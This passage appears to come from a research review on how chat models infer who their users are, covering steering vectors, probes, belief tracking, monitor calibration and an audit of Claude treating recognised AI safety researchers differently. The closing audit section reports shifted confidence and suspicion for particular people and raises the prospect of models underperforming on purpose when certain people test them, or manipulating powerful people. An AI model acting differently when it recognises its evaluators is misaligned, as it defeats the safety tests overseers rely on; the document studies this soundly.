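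The comparison with ordinary steering is somewhat uneven because *B* was trained to change answers to multiple-choice questions about the user, and the test used the same kind of question. The 78% is therefore strong evidence that the method can change Llama's elicited beliefs, but weaker evidence that it can change its advice. The researchers show altered travel tips, film recommendations and stories, but only as examples. Inferred intent also affects whether a model refuses a request.

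On Llama, steering changed 78% of answers about the targeted attribute, but also 37% of answers about the other 12 attributes. A user who corrected one entry on a dashboard built this way might unknowingly change several others.

### The default user

The vectors for different users were very similar, with an average cosine similarity of about 0.9, where 1 would mean they all pointed the same way. Their shared component represents the user a model assumes by default. In all three models, that user is male, European, middle-income, apolitical, emotionally neutral and well-intentioned. The probes' confidence was high only for the good intentions (0.98).

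Holmov and colleagues point out that this default depends partly on the conversations, because it averages over the people who happened to write them. It also differs from the "USA" default that Choi and colleagues found in models' replies, although both studies included Llama 3.1 8B. Holmov and colleagues asked the model about its user, while Choi and colleagues examined the assumptions in its replies, so the model may have different defaults for the two. When a monitor reports "male, European", it may only mean that the user has revealed very little. A dashboard would be more informative if it showed how far each reading had moved from the default.

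### Stated cues and natural conversations

A default is also a reason to be careful about training probes on users who announce their attributes. Holmov and colleagues built 15,000 short prompts that each open with an announcement, such as "Hi! I don't have much money", and then give an ordinary task. They trained probes on these prompts, modelling the probes on those in Neplenbroek and colleagues' 2025 study, which learned from users' introductions.

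On Llama, these probes scored 0.99 on new prompts with stated cues but only 0.43 on natural conversations, where random guessing would get about 0.34. The score averages over the possible values of each attribute, so rare values count as much as common ones. Probes trained on natural conversations scored 0.70 on such conversations and 0.72 on prompts with stated cues.

The likely explanation is that the first set of probes learned to recognise explicit statements. Each value had only four fixed phrasings, so a probe could do very well by detecting traces of "don't have much money" without finding whatever the model computes when it infers a low income from someone's worries about rent. Also, the researchers labelled the stated cues, while the model chose the labels for the natural conversations when asked.

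The probes trained on natural conversations had the advantage of tens of thousands of varied examples, so part of the gap may come from the quantity and variety of the data. But they also worked on stated cues, whereas the probes trained on stated cues did not work on natural conversations. A monitor for ordinary users therefore needs to be trained as well as tested on ordinary conversations.

### Cues that change film recommendations

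In their experiment with film requests, Yan and colleagues also examined whether an internal signal follows the changes in a model's recommendations. The five models had between 7 and 14 billion parameters. For each of 50 scenarios, the researchers compared the conversations that had cues to race, gender or age with the neutral version, and measured the signal as

*s* = ‖*h*(cued) − *h*(neutral)‖ / ‖*h*(request alone)‖

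which is the distance between the activations for the two conversations, relative to the size of the activation for the film request on its own.

They chose which layers to measure by copying the activation from a cued conversation into the neutral one, one layer at a time, and seeing how far the next-token probabilities moved towards those of the cued conversation. This is itself a causal test, and it avoids the exaggerated changes in the mortgage experiment because the model actually produced the copied activation.

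Recommendations tended to change more when the signal was larger. The correlation reached 0.87 for Asian cues on Llama 3 8B, and for Black cues it ranged from 0.49 to 0.82 across the five models, using a measure based on film descriptions. White cues did not significantly change any model's recommendations, and the correlation for them was at most 0.34.

Yan and colleagues acknowledge that the signal might represent the topic of the conversation rather than the user's identity. A model that has just read about Kwanzaa, an African American festival, may suggest films about Black families only because they fit that topic. Neplenbroek, Sarti and colleagues (2026), in *Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics*, give this explanation some support. They added questions about salaries, benefits, and medical, legal and political matters to thousands of real conversations. Where demographic groups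 received significantly different salary suggestions, the average gap between the most distinct groups was only $342, while suggestions in individual conversations could differ by $20,000. Topic was generally the best predictor. Llama suggested higher salaries when users talked about luxury travel and lower ones when they talked about job-hunting.

That study grouped users by their real attributes, though, which the models were bad at inferring. A model might wrongly infer that someone who asks about budget travel has a low income, and therefore suggest a lower salary. In the data this would look like an effect of topic, even though the model had acted on an inference about the user. To separate the two explanations, researchers would need to keep the topic fixed and steer the inferred income.

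### Removing the signal or asking the model to ignore it

Yan and colleagues also tried to remove the effect of one type of cue from conversations that contained two, such as race and age cues. They deleted the direction for one attribute from the activations of three of the models, and separately told the models to ignore that attribute. In conversations with race and age cues, deleting the race direction from Qwen3 8B reduced the share of films associated with a racial group by 13 percentage points, while the instruction reduced it by 5. On the film-description measure, deletion had up to 9.2 times the effect of the instruction on Qwen, and the instruction sometimes made Mistral 7B's recommendations more stereotyped.

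The researchers got these results by subtracting up to 5 times the component along the direction. At 5 times, this leaves four times the original amount pointing the opposite way. When they subtracted the component only once, which removes it exactly, the fall was 6 points instead of 13.

Their first random control was also too weak, because a random direction is nearly perpendicular to most activations and deleting it changes them very little. They ran a stricter control that changed the activations by the same amount as the real removal did. At exact removal, this control raised the share of race-associated films by about one point, so the 6-point fall from the real removal is good evidence that the direction matters. At the highest strength, the random changes also altered the film descriptions, so some of the 9.2-fold advantage must come from disturbing the activations in general.

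Removal did not always work better than the instruction. On Llama, the instruction reduced films associated with a gender or age group by 5 to 8 points, while removal slightly increased them. A broader evaluation, *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (2026), found that no current steering method did better than a prompt on either of two models when side effects were counted. So steering seems more useful for finding out what a model relies on than for correcting it.

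A check on general ability can miss such side effects. At the highest strength, accuracy on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell by no more than 2.8 points in any model, but only 39% to 59% of the recommended films stayed the same.

### Why removing one attribute disturbs others

If two attributes have overlapping directions, removing one takes away part of the other. Suppose *v̂*₁ is the direction for education and *v̂*₂ the direction for income. After the removal of education, the amount of income left in the activation is

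*v̂*₂ · *h*′ = *v̂*₂ · *h* − (*v̂*₁ · *h*)(*v̂*₁ · *v̂*₂)

If the activation has 5 units of education and 4 of income, and the overlap *v̂*₁ · *v̂*₂ is 0.6, removing the education component lowers the income signal from 4 to 1. Overlap is expected because education and income are correlated in the text that models learn from. Some attributes have nearly the same direction. Holmov and colleagues found an average cosine similarity of 0.91 among the directions for trust in AI, tolerance of errors, interaction style and intent.

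But overlap between two directions can't fully explain the side effects. Before removing a direction, Yan and colleagues made it perpendicular to the average direction for the other attribute, which by the formula above should have protected that attribute. This seemed to work on Mistral, where removing gender cut gender-associated films by 17 points and left race-associated films almost unchanged. But on Qwen, removing race also cut age-associated films by 10 points. The model may spread each attribute over several directions, so a single average misses much of it, or later layers may use one attribute to infer another. Ong and colleagues likewise found that the similarity between two directions explained at most 23% of the variation in side effects.

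Some of the disturbance may also be reasonable inference. A model that infers its user went to university can reasonably raise its estimate of their income, and some of the 37% movement in Llama's other attributes could be of this kind. In the Bayesian networks of older dialogue systems, a designer could see why a change to one variable altered another. Steering a chat model shows only that the attributes move together, which isn't enough to tell whether the model's inference is reasonable.

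### Tests on larger models

Causal tests can help determine which of a monitor's readings deserve a warning. A reading of race matters more if exact removal changes the recommendations, as it did on Qwen, than if the model makes the same decisions for both groups, as Gemma did with mortgages. Each kind of request has to be tested separately, because a user's inferred age might affect which films a model suggests but not how it explains gravity.

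It's uncertain how far these results apply to the most capable models. Holmov and colleagues studied three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, changing one layer in each, and Yan and colleagues tested removal only on models of about that size. A larger model may store the same inference in more places. Removing one direction could then leave the answer unchanged even though the model relies on the inference.

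Some evidence suggests that different models represent users in similar ways. Holmov and colleagues translated user vectors from one model to another and tested them on conversations where the two models' beliefs about the user differed. The output of the second model's probe then matched the first model's belief 53% to 54% of the time, compared with 30% for a random translation. But the test measured a probe's output, not the model's behaviour, and the models were all about the same size.

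Steering also requires access to a model's activations, which companies rarely give outsiders for their best models. Anthropic can run such tests on Claude. Its Transformer Circuits Thread describes one method, which involves editing a written description of the activations and converting the edit into a steering direction. Researchers without access to the activations can only change the conversation and compare the replies.

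## Tracking inferences from turn to turn and scoring the tracker

Most of the experiments described so far took one reading per conversation. A monitor running alongside a real chat must revise its readings as the user writes more, and combine results from tools that may disagree. Older dialogue systems did this to track a caller's goals. Their method needs one change here, because the hidden state is now what the chat model believes about its user rather than the caller's goals.

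### A belief about a belief

The following set-up is an untested illustration. Let *m* be what the chat model currently assumes about one attribute, such as that the user is a woman, that the user is a man, or neither. The monitor can't observe *m* directly, so it uses observations *o*, such as a probe's output, a decoder's answer, or the model's reply to a question about the user. It should ask that question in a separate copy of the conversation to avoid influencing the real one. The monitor keeps a probability *B*(*m*) for each possible value of *m* and updates it the same way a POMDP system updates *b*.

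In the update, the observation model, P(*o* | *m*), now describes the monitoring tools' errors instead of a speech recogniser's. The transition model describes how the chat model revises its assumptions after a new message, where it used to describe how users change their minds. The monitor doesn't need a user response model because it isn't used to infer what the user is like.

Suppose tests against revealed beliefs show that a probe outputs "female" in 80% of conversations where the chat model treats the user as a woman, and in 10% of the others. If the monitor starts with a probability of 0.2 that the model treats this user as a woman, one "female" output raises it to

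*B*(woman) = (0.2 × 0.8) / (0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.1) = 0.16 / 0.24 ≈ 0.67

This is the probability that the model treats the user as a woman, not that the user is one.

*Know You Before You Speak* (2026) describes a more common design, in which the hidden state is the user's actual condition. A transition model computes the probability of each new state given the previous state and the system's last action, and the estimated state helps shape the reply. Unlike an ordinary chat model, such a system keeps its assumptions in a separate place, as POMDP systems did.

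### How a strong default hides a cue

Probabilities are a poor way to display how much a message changed a reading. Log-odds are better:

ℓ = log( *p* / (1 − *p*) )

On this scale, Bayes' rule becomes addition. The new log-odds are the old log-odds plus the logarithm of how many times more likely the evidence is under one hypothesis than under the other.

The gender readings from the replication of TalkTuner's probes, which used the small model Llama 3.2 3B, show the difference:

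| Message | Log-odds of "male" | Probability of "male" |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | +2.75 | 0.94 |
| Mentions "dad of three" | +5.50 | 0.996 |
| Mentions "mum of three" | 0.00 | 0.50 |

The two cues are equally strong, each moving the log-odds by 2.75, or about 16 to 1. But "dad" raises the displayed probability of "male" by less than 6 points, while "mum" lowers it by 44 points and still leaves the display undecided. A woman who had just mentioned her three children might conclude that the model had missed the cue. Starting from even odds, "mum" would have lowered the probability to 0.06.

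Weaker cues barely change the display. Adding an emoji moved the gender reading by 0.62 on average, compared with 0.035 for a random edit. Starting from the default, a move of 0.62 towards "female" changes the display only from 94% to 89%. The effect was much larger when a user asked how to stay calm during turbulence on a nine-hour flight. One emoji changed the reading from 0.88 male to 0.90 female, and the reply focused more on anxiety and reassurance. That emphasis went away when the researcher kept the emoji but steered the model back towards "male". This is only one example, but it suggests that a monitor should show small cues before they add up to a change of label.

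A dashboard could show how far the log-odds have moved from their default, the value for a neutral message. The default is harder to interpret than the movement because it may come partly from the probe. Probes like these learn from conversations written to reveal the user's gender, so a neutral message is unlike anything in their training data. Holmov and colleagues found a male default in three other models by asking the models about the user, which makes it more likely that the chat model also contributes to the default.

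### Counting the same evidence twice

Suppose a probe gives a probability of 0.8 that the user is a woman. The user writes "thanks, go on", and the probe gives 0.8 again. A monitor that starts from even odds and treats the two readings as independent will multiply them:

(0.8 / 0.2) × (0.8 / 0.2) = 4 × 4 = 16, so *p* = 16/17 ≈ 0.94

After five such readings the result would be above 0.999, although the user has revealed nothing since the first.

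In an older system, each recognition result came from a new utterance, so it could count as new evidence. A chat model's activations depend on the whole conversation, so the second reading already includes the evidence behind the first. The monitor should add only the change in log-odds between readings, which is zero here, and stay at 0.8. Adding up all the changes in a conversation gives the latest reading, so the simplest sound tracker for a single probe shows that reading and discards the earlier ones.

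Earlier readings can still help if part of the probe's error is random. Averaging the log-odds over several tokens reduces random errors without inflating the confidence, but it can't correct an error that the wording causes, since the same words stay in the conversation. Similarly, a probe and a decoder that read the same activations will sometimes make the same mistake, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. A designer would have to measure how often they are wrong together.

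### How quickly a reading follows a change of user

Sometimes the evidence changes because another person takes over the keyboard. One researcher studied this with Llama 3.2 3B, using probes for four age groups trained on Chen and colleagues' conversations. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote test conversations with five user messages each, the first two from one age group and the last three from another. In 48 conversations the users announce the change, and in another 48 they don't. In an announced change, for example, a child asks about the biggest dinosaur and then writes that his mum is taking over the computer. She introduces herself and asks for educational dinosaur activities. In an unannounced one, a child asks for a story about a flying brontosaurus, and the next message is a request for a memo about project deadlines.

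After an announcement, the probe switched to the new age group almost immediately. Without one, the switch took between zero and two turns on average, depending on the new group, and was fastest for adolescents.

These results probably overstate how well the model tracks its user. The count stopped the first time the probe predicted the new group, so it doesn't show whether that prediction lasted. The topic often changed along with the user, and Garg could predict age in conversations like these from the wording alone. A probe that followed only the topic would have switched just as fast. A better test would keep the topic the same and leave out the announcement.

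The model's own answers were quite different from the probe's. In 600 conversations with a single user each, the researcher asked the model which of the four age groups the user belonged to, and it overwhelmingly answered "child". It also did badly when it had to answer with a six-character code for the group, which suggests that a tendency to avoid mentioning age was not the only problem. Steering the model towards the correct group improved both kinds of answer. A monitor that relied on asking this model would probably have displayed "child" before and after most changes of user.

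Replies may also lag behind a change, even when a reading keeps up. *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent* (2026) separates the effect of a change in what the user wants from the effect of a longer conversation. Accuracy fell when the added turns changed the user's intent further, but not when they repeated earlier turns. Training seems to reduce the difficulty, since fewer than 50 steps raised a small Qwen model from 64% to 76% on mathematics problems with changing intent.

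### When a direction changes its meaning

A designer normally trains a probe once and then keeps its weights fixed. This assumes that a direction in the activations means the same thing at turn 20 as at turn 1. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, tested that assumption for the difference between true and false answers. They gave Gemma 3 27B yes-or-no questions with each possible answer and trained a linear classifier to separate the true answers from the false ones. Then they put the questions at different points in a conversation and calculated

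margin = Σᵢ [ φ(*q*ᵢ, true answer) − φ(*q*ᵢ, false answer) ]

where φ is the classifier's log-odds that an answer to question *q*ᵢ is true. A negative margin means that the classifier has true and false the wrong way round.

In one demonstration, the user declared that it was "opposite day", the model gave two deliberately wrong answers, and the margin turned negative. The classifier might just have learned to detect which answer the model was supposed to give, so the researchers retrained it to separate true from false on both ordinary and opposite days. The margin still turned negative in longer conversations, such as one where the model discussed its own consciousness and another where it explained the spiritual power of chakras and eventually described itself as a god. This happened for questions about the topic of the conversation, while the margin for general science questions stayed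 roughly the same.

The reversals seem to depend on the role the model is playing. In a scripted argument between two copies of a model about whether they were conscious, the probe's reading swung back and forth with each speaker. Science fiction stories had much less effect than conversations. Reversals were somewhat weaker in the 12-billion-parameter Gemma and almost absent in the 4-billion one, so larger models may be harder to monitor with a fixed probe.

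A reversed reading may be right if the monitor's aim is to report what the model currently treats as true. Gemma answered 78% of the chakra questions correctly in an empty conversation and none of them after the chakra conversation, so the classifier's reading changed along with the model's answers. Reversals are a more serious problem for steering. Lampinen and colleagues found that steering along the same direction could have opposite effects at different points in a conversation. A control that made a model treat its user as an expert at turn 2 might do the reverse at turn 12.

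The study did not cover user attributes, but role play could also affect what a model infers about them. If a user asks to be an elderly king in a game, an age probe may report the king's age. The model's replies would also suit the king, and the monitor would need to separate the character from the person.

Retesting a probe at later turns is a simple precaution. *Don't Ask* (2026) reports such a test for probes of a model's own states, such as wellbeing and focus. On turns 2 to 10, the probes still separated the two extremes of each state in all 32 combinations of model and state, and the separation was significant in 31. But the average readings shifted, mostly between the first two turns. The wellbeing reading fell by 0.63 standard deviations between turns 1 and 10, but by only 0.17 between turns 2 and 10. Some of this shift may be a real change in the model. If it comes from the probe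 instead, a threshold set at turn 1 can put too many conversations in one group, even though the probe still separates the two groups.

### How far models fall short of Bayesian updating

A model may update its beliefs badly even if the monitor reads them perfectly. Qiu, Sha and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, measured how well models update using a task simple enough that they could calculate the ideal belief after every round.

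A simulated user chooses between three flights that differ in departure time, duration, number of stops and price. The user has a weight θₖ for each feature, with five possible values from a strong preference for low values to a strong preference for high ones. The user always picks the flight with the highest

*U* = Σₖ *o*ₖ θₖ

where *o*ₖ is the flight's value on feature *k*. Four features with five weights each make 625 combinations, or 624 without the user who has no preferences at all. The model recommends a flight and then learns which one the user chose. After each of five rounds, the researchers tested it on 100 new sets of flights.

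They compared the models with a "Bayesian Assistant", a program that starts by treating all 624 users as equally likely and updates their probabilities by Bayes' rule. Choosing at random would be right 33% of the time.

| Assistant | After one round | After five rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 37% | 37% |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 40% | 42% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 45% | 51% |
| Llama 3 70B | 45% | 58% |
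| Human participants | 39% | 47% |
| Gemma 2 9B trained on the users' choices | 50% | 61% |
| Gemma 2 9B trained on the Bayesian Assistant | 57% | 76% |
| Bayesian Assistant | 58% | 81% |

After five rounds, the best untrained model only matched what the Bayesian Assistant achieved after one. Neither 30 rounds nor instructions to reason step by step made a meaningful difference. Two of the researchers explain in *Teaching LLMs to reason like Bayesians* (van Steenkiste and Linzen, 2026) that models often fall back on simple rules, such as assuming that everyone wants the cheapest flight.

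Such a rule can work well for real people. When 500 recruited participants acted as users, the untrained models did well after one round but did not improve after that. A good default can therefore make a model seem to understand a user it has learned little about. To distinguish a good default from learning about the user, a tester has to include users with unusual preferences or measure improvement over several rounds.

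Training a model to copy the Bayesian Assistant worked better than training it on the users' actual choices, although the Bayesian Assistant was often wrong in early rounds. Its guesses are based on the evidence available at that point, which may not be enough to predict the user's actual choice. The benefit carried over to other tasks, with Gemma's accuracy rising from 37% to 66% on hotels and from 54% to 73% on shopping for real products. All these models are well behind current ones, and Qiu and colleagues leave open whether larger models or models trained to reason in words would benefit as much.

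They also asked the models questions such as "on a scale of 1 to 5, what is my preference for price?" and calculated recommendations from the answers. These were generally better than the recommendations the models made directly, so in this task the models' elicited beliefs contained information that their behaviour did not reveal.

In *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow*, Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues (2026) looked for the same gap in the activations of the three Gemma models. They trained probes to predict the Bayesian Assistant's probabilities for each preference and measured the divergence between the two, where zero is a perfect match. For beliefs after four rounds, the divergence at the best layer was 0.25 in the model trained on the Bayesian Assistant and 0.40 in the model trained on users' choices. Probes on the untrained model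 found no such signal, although they had the same conversations to learn from, so it is unlikely that the probes computed the probabilities entirely on their own.

The researchers then fed the probes' readings into the Bayesian Assistant's decision rule. For the Bayesian-trained model, this gave the ideal recommendation 86% of the time, against 84% for the model's own choices. For the model trained on users' choices, it gave 78% against 69%, so that model held information about its user that it did not fully use. An editing test supported this conclusion. The researchers changed the belief in the activations and scored how well each model's recommendations responded, with chance at about 0.5. The Bayesian-trained model scored 0.77, and the other model scored 0.52.

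The editing worked only in the middle layers. Probes could still read the belief in the upper layers, but changing it there had no effect. A tracker that used the upper layers could follow the user's preferences accurately from turn to turn and still predict the model's recommendations poorly.

### How the tracking challenges scored trackers

Williams and colleagues review the Dialog State Tracking Challenges, a series of shared tests. The first used calls about buses, and the second used restaurant searches in which callers could change their minds. The third extended the restaurant task to other tourist information, for which there was little training data.

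The simplest score was accuracy, the share of turns on which the tracker's most probable value was correct. Joint goal accuracy, which counts a turn as correct only if every slot is correct, falls quickly as slots are added. A tracker that got each of ten slots right 95% of the time, with independent errors, would get all ten right on about 60% of turns.

Accuracy ignores the rest of the probability distribution, so the challenges also measured the squared L2 distance between the tracker's probabilities and the truth:

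*L*2 = Σᵥ ( *b*(*v*) − *y*(*v*) )²

Here *b*(*v*) is the probability of value *v*, and *y*(*v*) is 1 for the correct value and 0 for the others. Suppose a user wants Italian food. One tracker gives Indian 0.5, Italian 0.4 and Chinese 0.1, and another gives Indian 1.0. Both have zero accuracy on this turn, but the first scores 0.5² + 0.6² + 0.1² = 0.62 and the second scores 2, the worst possible score. The first tracker's uncertainty still gives the system a reason to ask the user a question.

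ROC curves show whether a tracker's confidence scores separate its correct results from its errors. If the system accepts only results above a confidence threshold, raising the threshold rejects more errors but also more correct results. One measure in the challenges was the share of correct results a tracker could accept while also accepting errors on 5% of turns. This measure is relevant to a dashboard that shows a warning only when the tracker's confidence is high.

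The organisers also had to decide which turns to score. Scoring every turn gives a tracker repeated credit for a slot that nobody is discussing, while scoring only the last turn misses earlier errors that disrupted the conversation. They could also score a slot only on turns where it came up. The same choice arises when scoring a monitor of user attributes, because a display permanently set to "male" would earn credit on every turn with every male user.

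Each turn needed its own label because users' goals could change during a dialogue. If a caller switches from Chinese to Italian food at turn 4, the correct answer changes at turn 4, and a tracker that keeps its early guess loses credit from then on. In tests where goals never change, keeping the early guess can improve the score.

### Calibration of neural trackers

A tracker is calibrated if its values turn out to be correct about 80% of the time when it gives them a probability of 0.8. Researchers usually sort the predictions into groups by confidence and calculate the expected calibration error:

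ECE = Σₖ ( *n*ₖ / *N* ) · | accuracyₖ − confidenceₖ |

where *n*ₖ is the number of predictions in group *k* and *N* is the total. *Confidence Estimation for LLM-Based Dialogue State Tracking* (2024) applies this score, along with one based on ROC curves, to GPT-4 and Llama 3 8B.

The neural trackers that replaced POMDP systems were more accurate, but they often assigned probabilities near 1 to wrong answers. In *Uncertainty Measures in Neural Belief Tracking and the Effects on Dialogue Policy*, van Niekerk, Malinin and colleagues (2021) tried to restore useful estimates of uncertainty. They trained ten copies of a tracker on different random subsets of the MultiWOZ dialogues and averaged their outputs. The ensemble's calibration error was 6.8%, compared with 15.1% for a single tracker, but it took about 770 milliseconds per turn instead of 78. To reduce that time, they trained one tracker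 to reproduce the ensemble's average output and another to reproduce both the average and the disagreement among the ensemble's members.

They then built two dialogue systems on each tracker. One system received only the most likely values, and the other also received measures of uncertainty. People held about 550 conversations with each system and judged whether it had given them everything they needed.

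| Tracker | Joint goal accuracy | Calibration error | Success without uncertainty | Success with uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single | 51.1% | 15.1% | 49% | 67% |
| Imitates the average | 52.3% | 7.5% | 64% | 68% |
| Imitates average and disagreement | 51.2% | 7.1% | 66% | 72% |

Both systems in each row use the same tracker, so joint goal accuracy can't explain the difference in success. The 18-point gain in the first row is probably not typical. The researchers tested only one trained policy for each system, and the system without uncertainty in the first row did 15 points worse than the one in the second row, although their trackers were almost equally accurate, so its policy may have been a poor one. The gains of 4 and 5 points in the other rows are a safer estimate of what uncertainty adds.

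Disagreement within an ensemble can also show why a tracker is unsure. van Niekerk and colleagues calculate

knowledge uncertainty = *H*(average prediction) − average of *H*(each prediction)

where *H* is entropy, a measure of how spread out a set of probabilities is. If every member gives 0.5 for "male" and 0.5 for "female", the two terms are equal and the result is zero. The members agree that the evidence is ambiguous. If half the members are certain of "male" and half of "female", the average is still 0.5, but the result is as high as it can be. That usually means the input is unlike the training data.

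A monitor built from several probes could use the same calculation. A reading of 50% may mean that the chat model has not inferred the user's gender. It may also mean that the probes were not trained on this kind of conversation, in which case the reading is not evidence about the chat model.

### Scoring a monitor without a true label

Nobody can label what a chat model believes the way the challenges' organisers could label what a caller wanted, so scoring a monitor requires a substitute for those labels. Revealed beliefs are the best substitute for most purposes, and elicited probabilities are useful where scoring requires a full distribution.

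| Score | Substitute for the true label |
|---|---|
| Accuracy | The value that the model's replies most often assume |
| L2 distance or divergence | The probabilities the model gives when asked, or the shares of repeated replies that assume each value |
| ROC curve | Whether the replies assume the value the monitor named |
| Calibration | How often the replies fit readings of a given confidence |
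| Delay after a change | The turn at which the replies begin to fit the new user |

L2 distance suits this purpose particularly well because it can compare two distributions. In the challenges the truth was a single value, but a chat model may assign probability to several values. If the model's replies assume the user is a woman 60% of the time, a monitor that reports 0.6 should score better than one that reports 1.0, even if the user is a woman. Joint accuracy is less useful, because a user who wants to know whether the model has inferred that they are a beginner doesn't need the monitor to be right about every other attribute.

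Anyone reporting calibration needs to specify whose confidence they are measuring. If a monitor is well calibrated, then among conversations where it gives a probability of 0.8 that the chat model treats the user as a woman, the model's replies do so in about 80%. Whether 80% of those users are women depends on the chat model's accuracy, so a monitor can be well calibrated even when the chat model is badly wrong about its users.

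The substitute's faults, including the bias that a follow-up request can introduce, affect all these scores. Like a single probe's accuracy, the scores also need to be compared with those of a text-only classifier.

Some checks need no substitute at all. A Bayesian's next belief should on average equal the current one:

E[ *b*′ | *b* ] = *b*

A Bayesian who expected new evidence to raise a belief from 0.8 to 0.9 would already have raised it. *Martingale Score* (2025) uses this property to measure belief entrenchment, the tendency of a model's updates to follow from what it already believed. A tester could collect every conversation with a reading of 0.8 at turn 3 and average the readings at turn 6. The average should still be about 0.8, and an average of 0.94 would suggest that the model is entrenched or that the monitor is double counting evidence. The drift towards "child" that Neplenbroek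 and colleagues found in neutral conversations would also fail this test.

The test is limited because the property holds only if the test users resemble the mix of users implied by the model's prior, and because a monitor that always outputs 0.5 would pass. Failures may also be common. *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?* (2024) reports that in simple experiments with yes-or-no data, models generally satisfied the property over short sequences but deviated from it significantly over longer ones.

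### Predicting the next message

Predicting the user's next message would avoid the need for a substitute, because a tester can check the prediction against what the user actually writes. POMDP systems made such predictions with the user response model. A chat model can also make them if a developer adds the marker that opens the user's turn and lets the model continue.

Shekkizhar, Cosentino and Earle (2026), in *Beyond the Assistant Turn*, tried this with 11 open models. Each model answered a question and then wrote the user's next message, and a judge model decided whether that message reacted to the answer. When the models always chose the most probable next token, their messages rarely did. In the Qwen3.5 family, accuracy on a set of school maths problems rose from 42% for the smallest model to 97% for the largest, but five of the eight models never wrote a message that reacted to the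 answer on those problems. A common failure was to repeat the original question.

Choosing tokens more randomly raised the rate to 22% for a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model, so the model had some of the ability. Cutting off the end of the answer, which gives a user an obvious reason to respond, raised the rate from 1% to 55% for GLM-4.7 but left it at zero for that Qwen model. The messages that models write in the user's place are therefore unreliable evidence of what they assume about the user. A tester could instead calculate the probability a model assigns to the user's actual message, but Shekkizhar and colleagues did not examine this.

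Either way, this target rewards a monitor for knowing about the user rather than about the model. If a chat model mistakes a woman for a man, a monitor that wrongly reports "the model assumes a woman" may predict her next message better than one that correctly reports "the model assumes a man".

The model's next reply is a better target. A tester could have one predictor read the conversation *x* and another read both the conversation and the monitor's readout *r*, then compare how well they predict some feature *y* of the reply, such as the price of the hotels it recommends:

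gain = log P(*y* | *x*, *r*) − log P(*y* | *x*)

A positive average gain would mean that the readout gives the tester information about the model's behaviour that the conversation alone did not. Such a gain is hard to achieve, and several tools for reading activations failed a similar comparison in the 2026 study that Bazzani and Mossing cite.

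## Testing whether models treat recognised users differently

An audit of how a model treats its users needs no access to the model's activations. The auditor keeps the request the same, changes only the signs of who is asking, and compares the answers. For a user *u*, the result is a shift:

shift(*u*) = averageᵢ [ *y*(*u*, *i*) − *m*(*i*) ]

Here *y*(*u*, *i*) is a score for the model's answer to request *i*, such as the confidence it states, and *m*(*i*) is the average score when ordinary users make the same request.

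Models usually choose their words partly at random, so answers also vary when nothing about the user changes. The auditor therefore needs to know how much shifts vary among ordinary users. If their standard deviation is 1 point, a shift of 1 point is unremarkable, but a shift of 5 points is very unlikely to be due to chance.

Some differences in treatment are welcome, so an audit works best with requests for which the user's identity should be irrelevant. *Who's Asking?* (Akpinar, Lee and colleagues, 2025) argues that factual questions are such requests, and that a model should answer them truthfully whatever the user has disclosed.

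### Separating the name from the employer

Zhong and colleagues published an audit in August 2026 that tested whether models treat particular people differently. It used 280 user identities in four groups of 70.

| Group | Example | Background given to the model |
|---|---|---|
| General population | Kyle Joffrion | Student |
| Famous AI people | Eliezer Yudkowsky | MIRI, an AI safety organisation |
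| Unknown AI people | Kyle Joffrion | MIRI |
| Famous people outside AI | Christian Klien | Racing driver |

The names in the general population are invented. Each unknown AI person combines one of these names with the employer and email domain of a famous AI person. Comparing Yudkowsky with the Joffrion at MIRI shows the effect of the name, and comparing that Joffrion with the one in the general population shows the effect of the affiliation. The fourth group tests whether fame alone makes a difference.

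The researchers ran the main tests in Claude Code, which gives the model the user's email address. They added a working folder named after the user and a memory file with the user's name and background. Claude could often connect these details to a real person. When a famous user asked what it knew about them, Claude Sonnet 4.6 recalled specific achievements in 61% to 71% of cases, though it sometimes added that it wasn't sure the user was that person.

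### Small average shifts and a few large ones

Each identity made about 100 requests in each of four tasks. In the first, Claude said what it would do in a dilemma and then how confident it was that it would act that way. One dilemma involved a starving person who wasn't enrolled at a food bank that had just enough vouchers for the people who were. In the second, Claude estimated its chances of solving questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard test, but didn't try to solve them.

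The third task was to grade an exchange between a user and an assistant from 1 to 10. The fourth used borderline requests, such as asking how to create a convincing hoax for educational purposes. A judge model that couldn't see who had asked then rated each reply for refusal, substantive help and suspicion of the user. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did the grading task, and the newer Sonnet 5 did the other tasks.

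The average shifts for famous AI people were small. Claude was 1.4 percentage points less confident about its own behaviour and 1.5 points less confident of solving hard problems. Its grades were 0.11 points lower. It wrote out its reasoning 4 points more often when stating its confidence about a dilemma and 10 points more often on borderline requests. It refused about as often as for anyone else.

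A few people produced much larger shifts. For Amanda Askell, who leads the training of Claude's character at Anthropic, Claude's confidence in its own behaviour fell by 5.0 points. Ordinary users differed from one another by 0.44 points, and random variation in the answers added another 0.45, which gives a total spread of

√(0.44² + 0.45²) ≈ 0.63

Askell's shift is nearly eight times that. Claude was also suspicious of her borderline requests 7.3 points less often than usual and gave substantive help 8.1 points more often. With the linguist Emily Bender, Claude was suspicious 14 points more often and gave substantive help 13 points less often. These differences are less exceptional than the change in confidence, even though they look larger, because suspicion varies more between ordinary users, with a total spread of about 3 points.

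Only 23 of the 280 identities were AI safety researchers, but they took the top five places and eight of the top ten when Zhong and colleagues ranked everyone by the average size of their shifts. Unknown people with the same employers as the famous AI people shifted Claude's answers in the same direction but by less, so both name and affiliation seem to matter. Fame alone seems to matter little, since celebrities outside AI changed Claude's confidence by only 0.24 points in a version of the first task without reasoning.

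Zhong and colleagues found nothing obviously harmful in these scenarios. They also found no evidence that anyone named had sought special treatment, and they think the behaviour is almost certainly an accident of training. They worry that it could lead, for example, to models that deliberately underperform when certain people test them, or that manipulate powerful people. A more immediate problem is that many safety tests use invented people and companies, so they may miss behaviour that depends on recognising real ones.

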